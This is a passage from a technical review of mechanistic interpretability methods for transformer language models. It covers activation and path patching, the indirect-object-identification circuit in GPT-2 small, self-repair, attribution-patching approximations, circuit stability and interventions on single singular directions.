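$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 0.5,$$

so this one head's output recovers half of the difference between the two prompts. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it restored the clean logit difference completely. A head that works against the right answer has a negative effect.

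Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer, partly because probability can miss heads with negative effects. On the corrupted prompt, "Mary" might have a probability of only 2%. Lowering its logit by 1 would reduce that to about 0.7%, which is easy to overlook. The same drop would reduce a probability of 50% to 27%.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

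The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the head's output. Suppose a head always writes 5 along some direction, plus 1 if the repeated name came first in the sentence or minus 1 if it came second, so its normal outputs are 6 and 4.

Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, which removes the constant 5 along with the information about the names. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may depend on such constants, and they found the results of zero ablation noisy. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, 5, which removes only what varies between prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another prompt, here 4 or 6. It is the only one of the three that always uses a value the head really produces, but a single replacement may equal the original value, so one has to average over many.

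In mean ablation, the choice of prompts to average over determines what information the ablation removes. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the fact that some name is repeated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". They took a separate average for each sentence template to preserve information about grammar.

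### Patching in both directions

Copying a head's clean output into a corrupted run tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the answer. The reverse patch, which copies the corrupted output into a clean run, tests whether the clean output is necessary. The normalised effect of the reverse patch is the share of the logit difference that it removes.

The two tests can disagree completely. For example, two heads might determine a model's answer, giving a logit difference of 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one.

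| How the heads combine | Restore one head in the corrupted run | Corrupt one head in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 3 (effect 1) | 3 (effect 0) |
| Both heads are needed | −1 (effect 0) | −1 (effect 1) |
| Each head adds 2 | 1 (effect 0.5) | 1 (effect 0.5) |

If either of two heads is enough to produce a behavior, a researcher who ablates them one at a time will see no effect and may conclude that neither matters. Ablating both would reveal the mistake, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, so testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Restoring one head at a time finds redundant heads with far fewer tests, but misses heads that only work together. Both methods are therefore worth using, and a paper that reports an effect should state whether it removed or restored heads.

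### Following paths between heads

Patching a head's whole output measures its total effect, including everything that later components do in response. To find out where the effect goes, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes what one chosen component receives from the head. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a new prompt, and store the outputs of all heads.
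2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sending head its output from the new prompt, and hold every other head at its original output. Let the MLPs and layer normalisation respond as usual.
3. Record what the receiving component would compute from this altered stream. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream.
4. Run the original prompt a last time with the recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it respond, and measure the change in the logit difference.

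Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any route that passes through a third head. If the receiver is the final stream, the experiment therefore measures how the sending head affects the logits through routes that include no other head.

Wang and colleagues used this method to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the logits, taking the new prompts from the set with three different names. Replacing the direct contributions of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most, so they called these heads name movers. On average, the heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary", and the more they attended to a name, the more they wrote in its direction. Wang and colleagues also simulated full attention to a name by multiplying the residual stream at that name by the OV matrix. For each of the three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared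 with less than 20% for an average head.

Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had a large effect in the opposite direction. These "negative name movers" attend to names as the name movers do, but they lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

A search for heads that influence the name movers' queries then led to the four inhibition heads. Changing what those heads sent made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The inhibition heads' values in turn depended on the duplicate-token heads and on two induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9. The induction heads attend from the second "John" to the word after the first one, with the help of previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11, and they help mark where the first "John" was.

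### What the signal contains

To find out whether the inhibition heads send the name "John" or its position, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from prompts that changed one or both. Some prompts used random names in the same positions, and others swapped the positions of the first two names.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
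| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The entries are logit differences, and a simple sum approximates them well:

$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{name}},$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{\text{name}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, a random or the inverted name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. Further back, the duplicate-token and induction heads seem to send almost only position. Patching in a different position from these heads lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads did, and patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

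Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should make it err more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the increase. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

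### Removing the name movers

To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed the three they had found. The logit difference fell by only 5%. The three heads would look almost irrelevant by that test alone, even though they contribute most directly to the answer.

Repeating the path patching after removing the name movers showed how other heads had compensated. The negative name movers suppressed the right answer less than before, and head 10.7 began to promote it. Several heads that had contributed little now contributed a lot, and the researchers labelled eight of these backup name movers. Only four of the eight closely resembled ordinary name movers. Two attended to both names equally and copied both, and the other two mostly tracked "John".

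*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains part of this by the name movers' effect on later attention. The name movers' output makes the backup heads attend less to the name that the name movers copied. Without that output, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it, and the negative heads suppress it less.

This complicates any test of whether a circuit is complete. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside its 26 heads was mean-ablated, but a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful to the full model. The stricter test was to remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model and check whether both got worse by the same amount. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes such as the name movers. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two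 logit differences, almost as large as the original logit difference. The full model must have ways to do the task that the circuit leaves out.

### How common self-repair is

Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

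They used prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and removed one attention layer at a time by resample ablation, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Some late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. Except late in the network, a layer's direct contribution to the answer's logit poorly predicted how much that logit fell when the layer was removed.

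Whole layers are large targets, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads, and did so on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the right token's logit and the change one would expect if nothing else responded:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 directly to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. In several families of models, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where they had the largest direct effect. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes removing a head with a positive direct effect improved the prediction.

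Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which isn't a backup mechanism at all. Removing a head usually makes the final residual stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

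Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.51 and the rescaling raises it by 0.3, for a net change of −0.21. A 2% change in scale thus offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this figure as only a rough guide.

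The ratio also depends on the type of ablation. For head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, it was above 1 on 91% of the tokens examined with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Another part of the repair comes from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what the head writes. When the head is ablated, these neurons have less to cancel, so they cancel less. Neither mechanism requires the model to have learned to repair itself.

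A circuit search can usually still find the most important heads despite self-repair, because a few heads tend to matter so much more than the rest that they rank highest even when their measured effects are halved. Self-repair is more likely to hide borderline heads, and heads in narrow tasks such as IOI, where the repair can be nearly complete. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation factors fixed, or patching paths instead of whole outputs. Comparing a head's direct effect with its ablation effect also helps, because a large gap between them shows that later components have responded to the ablation.

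### Choices that change the result

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One swaps a key word for a similar one, as in the Mary and John example, and the other adds random noise to the word's embedding. Earlier work had used noise to locate factual recall in the early and middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the faint peak from swapping words.

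On IOI, they patched each head of GPT-2 small separately over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. With probability as the metric, swapping words detected three of the four inhibition heads and one of the three name movers, while adding noise detected two inhibition heads and no name movers. With the logit difference as the metric, the two methods agreed on the inhibition heads and name movers, but only adding noise detected a duplicate-token head. Every detected head was part of the known circuit, so the methods differed only in which of its heads they found. All the methods missed important heads, which suggests that finding a circuit requires path patching as well as patching single outputs.

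Noise also made head 0.10 appear to hurt performance on the task, although on normal prompts it helps by detecting the repeated name. This head is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding almost directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words, which produces a corrupted prompt that the model could plausibly receive. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) cites 2024 work by Miller and others as further evidence that circuits depend on how a researcher perturbs the model.

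Even a natural corrupted prompt can be a poor contrast. In the "greater-than" task, a model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. The usual corrupted prompt replaces the first year's last two digits with 01. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, object that the model still has to compare numbers, since "00" would be wrong. Using a method that adds up contributions without patching, they found that the same heads were important with 01 as with the original year, but that the task-specific heads became less important with 00.

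This doesn't show what patching would have found with each contrast, but the objection also applies to patching. Patching can only detect a head whose output differs between the two prompts. On IOI, Ferrando and Voita found several heads, including previous-token heads, that contributed to both the original and the contrast prompts. Comparing the prompts shows almost no effect for such heads, even if the model couldn't do the task without them.

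### Fast approximations to patching

An edge is a connection from one component's output to another's input. Testing every edge takes at least one run of the model per edge and prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with an estimate from gradients. If an edge's activation is $a^0$ on the corrupted prompt and $a^K$ on the clean one, EAP multiplies the change $a^K - a^0$ by the gradient of the metric with respect to $a$. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every edge.

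A gradient at one point can badly misestimate the effect of a large change. Suppose an activation rises from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 4 on the clean one, and the metric rises by the same amount but levels off once the activation reaches 4. The gradient at the clean end is zero, so EAP computed there gives the edge a score of 0, although the edge accounts for a change of 4 in the metric.

EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. The intermediate inputs $x^k$ are mixtures of the prompts' embeddings. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a variant called CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step:

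$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a},\qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

Here $M$ is the metric, and the score of an activation with several entries is the sum of the entries' scores. In the example, suppose there are two steps and the activation completes its rise in the first. The gradients at the start of the steps are 1 and 0. EAP-IG gives $2\times(1+0)=2$, and CEAP gives $1\times4+0\times0=4$, the correct answer.

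To find a circuit, researchers average each edge's score over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute scores.

### How stable the circuits are

Méloux and colleagues tested how much these circuits change when the data or settings change. They first measured the effects of edges in GPT-2 small exactly, without gradients. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For the EAP estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

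An average over prompts can be reliable even when results vary widely between prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 1,000 independent prompts is still accurate to about 3%. Much of the instability in which edges a circuit includes comes from the score cut-off, because a small change in two nearly equal scores can put one edge in the circuit and leave the other out.

They then drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling prompts with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two circuits combined. The index averaged 0.56 over three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B). Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. The Llama models were less stable than GPT-2 small.

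Changing the settings had larger effects. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 10 edges, only three of which were in the 28-edge reference circuit. The Jaccard index between the two circuits was 0.09. Their difference in size explains part of this, since the index would have been only 0.36 even if all 10 edges had been in the reference circuit. The two circuits disagreed with the full model equally often, on about 20% of prompts, so faithfulness doesn't help to choose between them.

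The index for IOI fell as low as 0.07, but this result is less informative because we would expect circuits this poor to differ. They had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues propose reporting the average index over at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. But the index counts every edge equally, so a circuit could fall below 0.8 because weak edges near the cut-off change, even if its important edges stay the same.

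Better estimates can remove some of the instability. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from each of several datasets and compared the resulting circuits. In two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so the gain in stability didn't come from choosing irrelevant edges.

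Differences in wording are a harder problem because they can change which circuit is found. Wu and colleagues also ran circuit discovery separately on each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement, such as "The book on the table", which calls for a singular verb. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none between groups. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M. Franco and colleagues traced signals without patching and also found that IOI circuits vary with the prompt's format.

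Méloux and colleagues report a fairly high index of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, which seems to conflict with this. But the two studies measured different things. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and an average can combine several mechanisms into one circuit that looks stable. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers every wording of a task. Their evidence is strong for the templates they tested, but results from two groups of templates don't show that the number of mechanisms keeps growing with the number of templates.

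Some apparent instability comes from the metric. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as

$$\Big|1-\frac{\text{change in the metric for the circuit}}{\text{change in the metric for the full model}}\Big|,$$

where the change is from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. If the full model changes by 3 and the circuit by 3.2, the unfaithfulness is 0.07. If they change by 0.1 and 0.3, it is 2, although the circuit is off by the same amount. The very bad scores on individual prompts came mostly from cases like the second, where the model itself hardly responded. The normalised effect of a single head has the same weakness, so it is safer to average the logit differences over prompts before dividing.

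### From dependence to function

A component may also do different things on different inputs, and an experiment on one task cannot rule this out. For example, the backup name movers look inactive on normal IOI prompts, but Rushing and Nanda report that they do move names in more general text. Ablation on IOI alone would suggest that these heads move names only when other heads are ablated.

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 conference paper, tested whether individual weights can be understood across the whole training distribution instead of on one task. A language model wrote a short account of when each weight matters, and the researchers checked it on new data. The accounts held up for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in models trained to have few connections, and for only 5% to 9% in ordinary models. Weights are much smaller units than heads, but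 these results suggest that most components of ordinary models have no simple role that holds across the whole training distribution.

A causal claim should therefore specify the behaviour, the prompts and the intervention. For example, path patching supports the claim that head 9.9 contributes to the logit difference on prompts from these 15 templates, as measured by replacing its direct output with its output on sentences with three different names. Calling head 9.9 "the model's name-copying head" is a stronger claim, because it describes what the head computes and implies that the description holds on other text.

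Well-chosen patches can narrow down what information a head sends, as the experiments on position and name did for the inhibition heads. Patching a single direction inside a head's output is more precise, but it can produce an effect through a route the model doesn't normally use. Patches don't show how the head obtains the information it sends. Wang and colleagues had good causal evidence that the duplicate-token heads send the position of the earlier name, but they say they didn't have time to check whether the heads' QK matrices respond to identical tokens and whether their OV matrices copy information about position. Both checks require looking at the weights.

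## Testing single singular directions by intervention

Patching can show that a model depends on a head, but a head in GPT-2 small can write along 64 output directions at once, and a given task may need only a few of them. Decomposing the head's weights gives a list of candidate directions. Changing only what the head writes along one of them tests a spectral hypothesis such as "this output direction carries the inhibition signal". If the hypothesis is right, the model's behaviour should change.

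### Four ways to change one direction

Let $z$ be the attention-weighted average of the tokens that a head reads at some position. Leaving biases aside, the head's output there is

$$h = \sum_{k=1}^{64} c_k\,u_k, \qquad c_k = \sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot z),$$

so $c_k$ is the amount the head writes along output direction $u_k$ on this prompt. Every intervention on a single direction replaces $c_k$ with something else:

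- Removing the direction sets $c_k$ to zero, which is the same as setting the singular value $\sigma_k$ to zero in the weights.
- Scaling multiplies $c_k$ by a factor, or replaces it with a number the researcher picks.
- Swapping replaces $c_k$ with its value $c_k'$ on another prompt.
- Masking uses the mixture $m_kc_k + (1-m_k)c_k'$, where $m_k$ lies between 0 and 1, and an optimiser finds values of $m_k$ for all directions together.

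For a QK matrix, the same changes apply to each term's contribution to the attention score, before the softmax.

Removal is a zero ablation along one direction, with the same drawback, and swapping is activation patching along one direction.

GPT-2 small has 9,216 singular directions in its OV matrices alone, so a researcher also needs a way to choose which to test. They can pick directions from the weights before running the model, or use an optimiser to select directions by their effect on the model's output.

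### Choosing directions with the composition score

Merullo and colleagues chose from the weights. They started from the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced to measure how strongly a later head reads what an earlier head writes:

$$\mathrm{CS}(W_B, W_A) = \frac{\lVert W_BW_A\rVert_F}{\lVert W_B\rVert_F\,\lVert W_A\rVert_F}.$$

Here $W_A$ is the earlier head's OV matrix. $W_B$ is the later head's OV matrix if the connection runs through its values, its QK matrix if through its keys, and the transpose of its QK matrix if through its queries.

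In GPT-2 small the score turned out to be very noisy. Pairs of heads known to interact in the IOI circuit didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. Writing both matrices as sums of singular terms helps to explain this. If the later head reads along directions $q_l$ with strengths $\tau_l$, then

$$\mathrm{CS}^2 = \frac{\sum_{k,l}\sigma_k^2\,\tau_l^2\,(q_l\cdot u_k)^2}{\sum_{k,l}\sigma_k^2\,\tau_l^2}.$$

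The squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines over all 4,096 pairs of an output direction and a reading direction. If all the singular values are equal and one output direction exactly matches one reading direction while the rest are unrelated, the match raises the score only from about 0.036 to 0.039. If the singular values are unequal, the directions with the largest values dominate the average, whether or not the two heads use them to communicate.

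Merullo and colleagues therefore replaced $W_A$ with one of its singular terms at a time. The score for term $k$ is

$$\mathrm{CS}_k^2 = \frac{\sum_l\tau_l^2\,(q_l\cdot u_k)^2}{\sum_l\tau_l^2}.$$

In the same example, the matching term now scores 0.125 and the others stay near 0.036. The strength $\sigma_k$ also cancels, so a weak term can score as highly as a strong one.

The decomposed scores were much clearer. Each inhibition head had one term that composed with name-mover head 9.9 far more strongly than its other terms did. For head 8.6, this was term 8.6.2, whose score was five standard deviations above the average. (The third number ranks a head's singular terms by strength, starting from zero, so 8.6.2 is the third strongest.) Duplicate-token head 3.0 had two such terms, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, which composed strongly with the values of the inhibition heads. In long sequences of random tokens,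 these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

A later alternative removes the singular values altogether. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare the 64-dimensional subspace that one head writes to with the subspace that another reads from. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the Projection Kernel is

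$$\mathrm{PK} = \lVert U^\top U'\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other, and each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. If the subspaces share some dimensions exactly and are otherwise perpendicular, PK counts the shared dimensions. Two random subspaces of this size in GPT-2 small would have a PK of about 5.3.

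Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the measures by ranking pairs of heads on each one and checking whether the top pairs contained heads with a known role, mostly in the IOI circuit. The area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over connections through queries, keys and values, was 0.395 for PK and 0.265 for the composition score. A random ranking would score roughly 0.25, because a quarter of the heads counted as having a known role, so the composition score was barely better than chance. PK did worse on connections through values, scoring 0.289, while two general measures of matrix similarity scored above 0.4.

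These comparisons used the composition score on whole matrices, so they don't show whether PK is better than the decomposed version. PK also gives every dimension equal weight, which dilutes a connection that uses a single direction. In the example with one perfect match, PK would rise from 5.3 to only 6.2, out of a maximum of 64. However, PK works with rotary position encoding, because rotating a head's queries doesn't change the subspace that the query weights read. Merullo and colleagues could not calculate their query and key scores for models with that encoding.

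### Removing and scaling the inhibition directions

The composition scores predict which directions matter to head 9.9. To test this, Merullo and colleagues measured the inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the indirect object minus its attention to the first mention of the subject. The score is 1 if the head attends only to "Mary", −1 if it attends only to the first "John", and 0 if it attends to both equally.

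Researchers set one singular value at a time to zero in each inhibition head and ran the edited model on IOI prompts. Removing the direction with the highest composition score generally cut the inhibition score by 7 to 14%. This is a substantial effect for one of 64 directions in one of four heads with similar functions.

The reverse test kept only the best-composing direction in each of the four inhibition heads and removed the rest. The average inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the direction with the largest singular value in each head instead lowered the score to 0.04. Both edits keep four directions out of 256, so the number of directions can't explain the difference. Singular value alone would have been a poor guide to which directions to test.

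They also used scaling to find out what the signal encodes. On 200 IOI prompts, half with the indirect object first and half with the subject first, they replaced the whole output of an inhibition head with a chosen multiple of one output direction. This removed any information from the prompt that the inhibition head would have passed to head 9.9. For direction 8.10.1, a negative multiple increased inhibition when the subject came first and decreased it when the indirect object came first. A positive multiple did the opposite. The sign of the multiple therefore determines whether head 9.9 avoids the first name or the second, whatever the names are. Directions from random heads, and directions outside the channel, did not have this effect.

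This agrees with the patching experiments by Wang and colleagues, who found that the inhibition heads mostly send information about position. The new result is more specific because it locates a position signal along a single direction in the residual stream, and that direction comes from the weights.

The mechanism found in GPT-2 small also appears in Pythia-160M. Merullo and colleagues used path patching to find one inhibition head there, 6.6, which acts on a mover head, 9.5. A single term, 6.6.2, carried most of head 6.6's inhibition signal.

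### Strong composition without an effect, and the reverse

The weights didn't always predict the effect of removing a term. Inhibition head 7.3 also had a term that composed strongly with head 9.9, but removing that term made little difference.

Direction 8.3.0 is a clearer failure. Merullo and colleagues searched every earlier head for terms that compose with head 9.9's QK matrix, and this one scored highest. Yet removing it lowered the inhibition score on IOI prompts by less than 0.01. A high composition score shows that the later head can read the direction, but the earlier head may still write little along it on a particular task, because $c_k$ also depends on $z$.

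Head 8.3 may instead mark words that would make a plausible continuation, which head 9.9 could then copy. After "I saw the book. I am reading the", head 8.3 put about 35% of its attention on "book", compared with about 5% when the verb didn't suit the noun. But the causal evidence is weak. Adding −1000 times direction 8.3.0 to the residual stream raised head 9.9's attention to the relevant word only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect was inconsistent across examples.

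The method also missed a well-established connection. Induction head 5.5 depends on previous-token head 4.11 through its keys, but none of head 4.11's terms stood out. One possible reason is that a previous-token head passes on the identity of a token, and distinguishing thousands of tokens takes many directions, while distinguishing the first position from the second takes just one. If so, a search for outlying directions will tend to find simple signals but miss those that need many directions.

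### Learning a mask over all directions

Instead of choosing directions from the weights, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, let an optimiser choose them. They decomposed every QK matrix, OV matrix and MLP weight matrix in GPT-2 small, with the biases folded in, and gave each singular direction a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1. They then kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the masks to minimise

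$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big[p(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_{\mathcal{M}}(y\mid x)\big] + \lambda\sum_k m_k.$$

The first term, the KL divergence, measures how far the masked model's next-token probabilities $p_{\mathcal{M}}$ are from the original model's probabilities $p$, and is zero if they are identical. The second term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every direction kept, so the optimiser should keep a direction only if removing it would increase the KL divergence by more than $\lambda$.

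In the OV and MLP matrices, a masked-out direction receives its input from a corrupted prompt instead of the original one. The masks therefore select directions whose content has to come from the original prompt. In the QK matrices, masking removes the direction, because mixing in scores from a corrupted prompt could produce misleading attention patterns and make the optimiser discard useful directions.

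Ahmad and colleagues tried this on IOI, the greater-than task, and a pronoun task in which the model completes sentences such as "So Mary is a very good athlete, isn't" with "she".

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70, 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75, 0.77 | 0.86 |

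Exact match presumably means how often the masked model's top prediction matches the full model's. On IOI, keeping about 9% of all the directions in GPT-2 small preserves most of the behaviour, but that is still roughly 3,200 directions, far too many to interpret one by one.

Exact match is much lower on greater-than than on IOI, although the KL divergence is about the same. This may be partly because each greater-than prompt has many correct answers, so a small shift in the probabilities can change which one is most likely. Still, the kept directions don't reproduce the model's top prediction on two-thirds of the prompts.

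Ahmad and colleagues report that the learned directions gave a much lower KL divergence than random directions or those with the largest singular values, though their main text gives no figures for either baseline. Some advantage is expected, since the learned directions were optimised for low KL divergence and the baselines were not optimised at all. A fairer comparison would be to learn a mask over other ways of splitting the same matrices into rank-1 terms.

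The masks provide another example of a strong direction that doesn't matter to a task. The first OV direction of head 11.7 has a singular value of 22.07, and its top output tokens include "herself" and "her". On the pronoun task, the optimiser gave it a mask value of nearly zero. The input along this direction averaged 0.755 when the right answer was "he" and 0.774 when it was "she", so the head promotes feminine words almost equally in both cases. The first direction of head 10.9 has a singular value of only 9.15, but its input averaged −0.273 for "he" and 0.652 for "she", and the optimiser kept it fully.

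However, a mask value near zero doesn't prove that a direction is irrelevant. If two directions do the same job, the optimiser can reduce the penalty by dropping one. This may have happened on the greater-than task. On 90.9% of prompts, one direction in head 9.1 gave its highest score to the last two digits of the starting year, which is the token the model has to compare against. Its mask value was 0.00003, while other directions in the same head that did much the same thing had values of 1.

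### Three directions in one head

Ahmad and colleagues then looked at what the selected directions respond to in name-mover head 9.6. They computed each QK term's contribution to the attention score for every token in the IOI prompts, and picked out three terms, which they number from one:

| Term | Mask value | Proposed role | Evidence from IOI prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | Detects the start of the text | The first token scores far higher than any other |
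| 7 | 0.64 | Separates people from actions | Names average +3.52, verbs −4.44 |
| 28 | 0.97 | Detects names | First mentions of "Susan" and "Kevin" score 4.05 and 5.22, "the" 0.50 |

A head that Wang and colleagues assigned one role to seems to combine several operations. The term with the highest mask value is only the 28th strongest.

The labels are less certain. In the examples for term 28, "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85, while a second mention of "Kevin" scores 2.07 and "to" scores 1.93. The term responds more to "and" than to a repeated name, so it isn't simply a name detector. In these prompts, "and" usually stands between the two names at the start, so the term might respond to tokens near the start or to tokens in a list of people.

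Reading activations this way is also observation, not intervention. The mask is causal evidence that the selected directions together preserve the predictions, but it doesn't show that term 7 affects the output by separating people from actions. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet establish the causal role of each direction, and they suggest adding activation patching.

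### Interventions at amplified strength

They did intervene on individual directions in the pronoun task. For each OV direction related to gender, they calculated its average input on "he" prompts and on "she" prompts. They then moved the model's final residual stream by

$$\Delta = s\sum_k\sigma_k\,(a_k' - v_k\cdot z)\,u_k,$$

where $a_k'$ is the average input for the opposite gender and $s$ is an amplification factor. At $s=1$ this is an ordinary swap. At $s=20$ the change is 20 times as large.

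| Correct pronoun | Amplification | Logit difference, before and after | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 1 | 2.53, −1.10 | 83.5% |
| he | 2 | 2.53, −3.82 | 100% |
| he | 20 | 2.53, −42.31 | 100% |
| she | 1 | 2.84, 1.01 | 4.7% |
| she | 2 | 2.84, −1.73 | 67.0% |
| she | 20 | 2.84, −40.82 | 100% |

The logit difference is the correct pronoun's logit minus the other pronoun's. At natural strength, the swap removed nearly two-thirds of this difference on "she" prompts, which is good evidence that these directions contribute to the choice of pronoun. But the swap changed the prediction on fewer than 5% of those prompts. The complete reversals that Ahmad and colleagues emphasise require amplification.

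The amplified results add little to what the weights already show. Multiplying these output directions by the unembedding matrix raises the logits of gendered pronouns, so adding a large enough multiple of one to the final residual stream will change the pronoun even if the model normally writes almost nothing along that direction. The results at $s=1$ are more informative because they use amounts that the model itself produces.

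### The subspace illusion

Even a swap at natural strength can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can change the output exactly as expected although the model doesn't use that direction for the task. They call this an interpretability illusion.

Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt and $a'$ its activation on another prompt. Patching along a unit vector $r$ gives

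$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + (r\cdot a' - r\cdot a)\,r.$$

Patching along $r$ changes the output only if the two prompts differ along $r$ and later layers respond to $r$. The illusion arises when $r$ combines two unrelated directions, one along which the prompts differ and another to which later layers respond.

Take an activation with two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts, but no later layer reads it. The second affects the output, but it is zero on both prompts. Let $a = (-1, 0)$ and $a' = (1, 0)$, and patch along the diagonal $r = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections are −0.71 and 0.71, so the patch adds $(1, 1)$ and gives

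$$a_{\text{patched}} = (0, 1).$$

The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, a value it doesn't have on either prompt. The patch turned a difference that later layers don't use into a signal along a normally dormant pathway. Patching the whole activation would give $(1,0)$ and leave the output unchanged.

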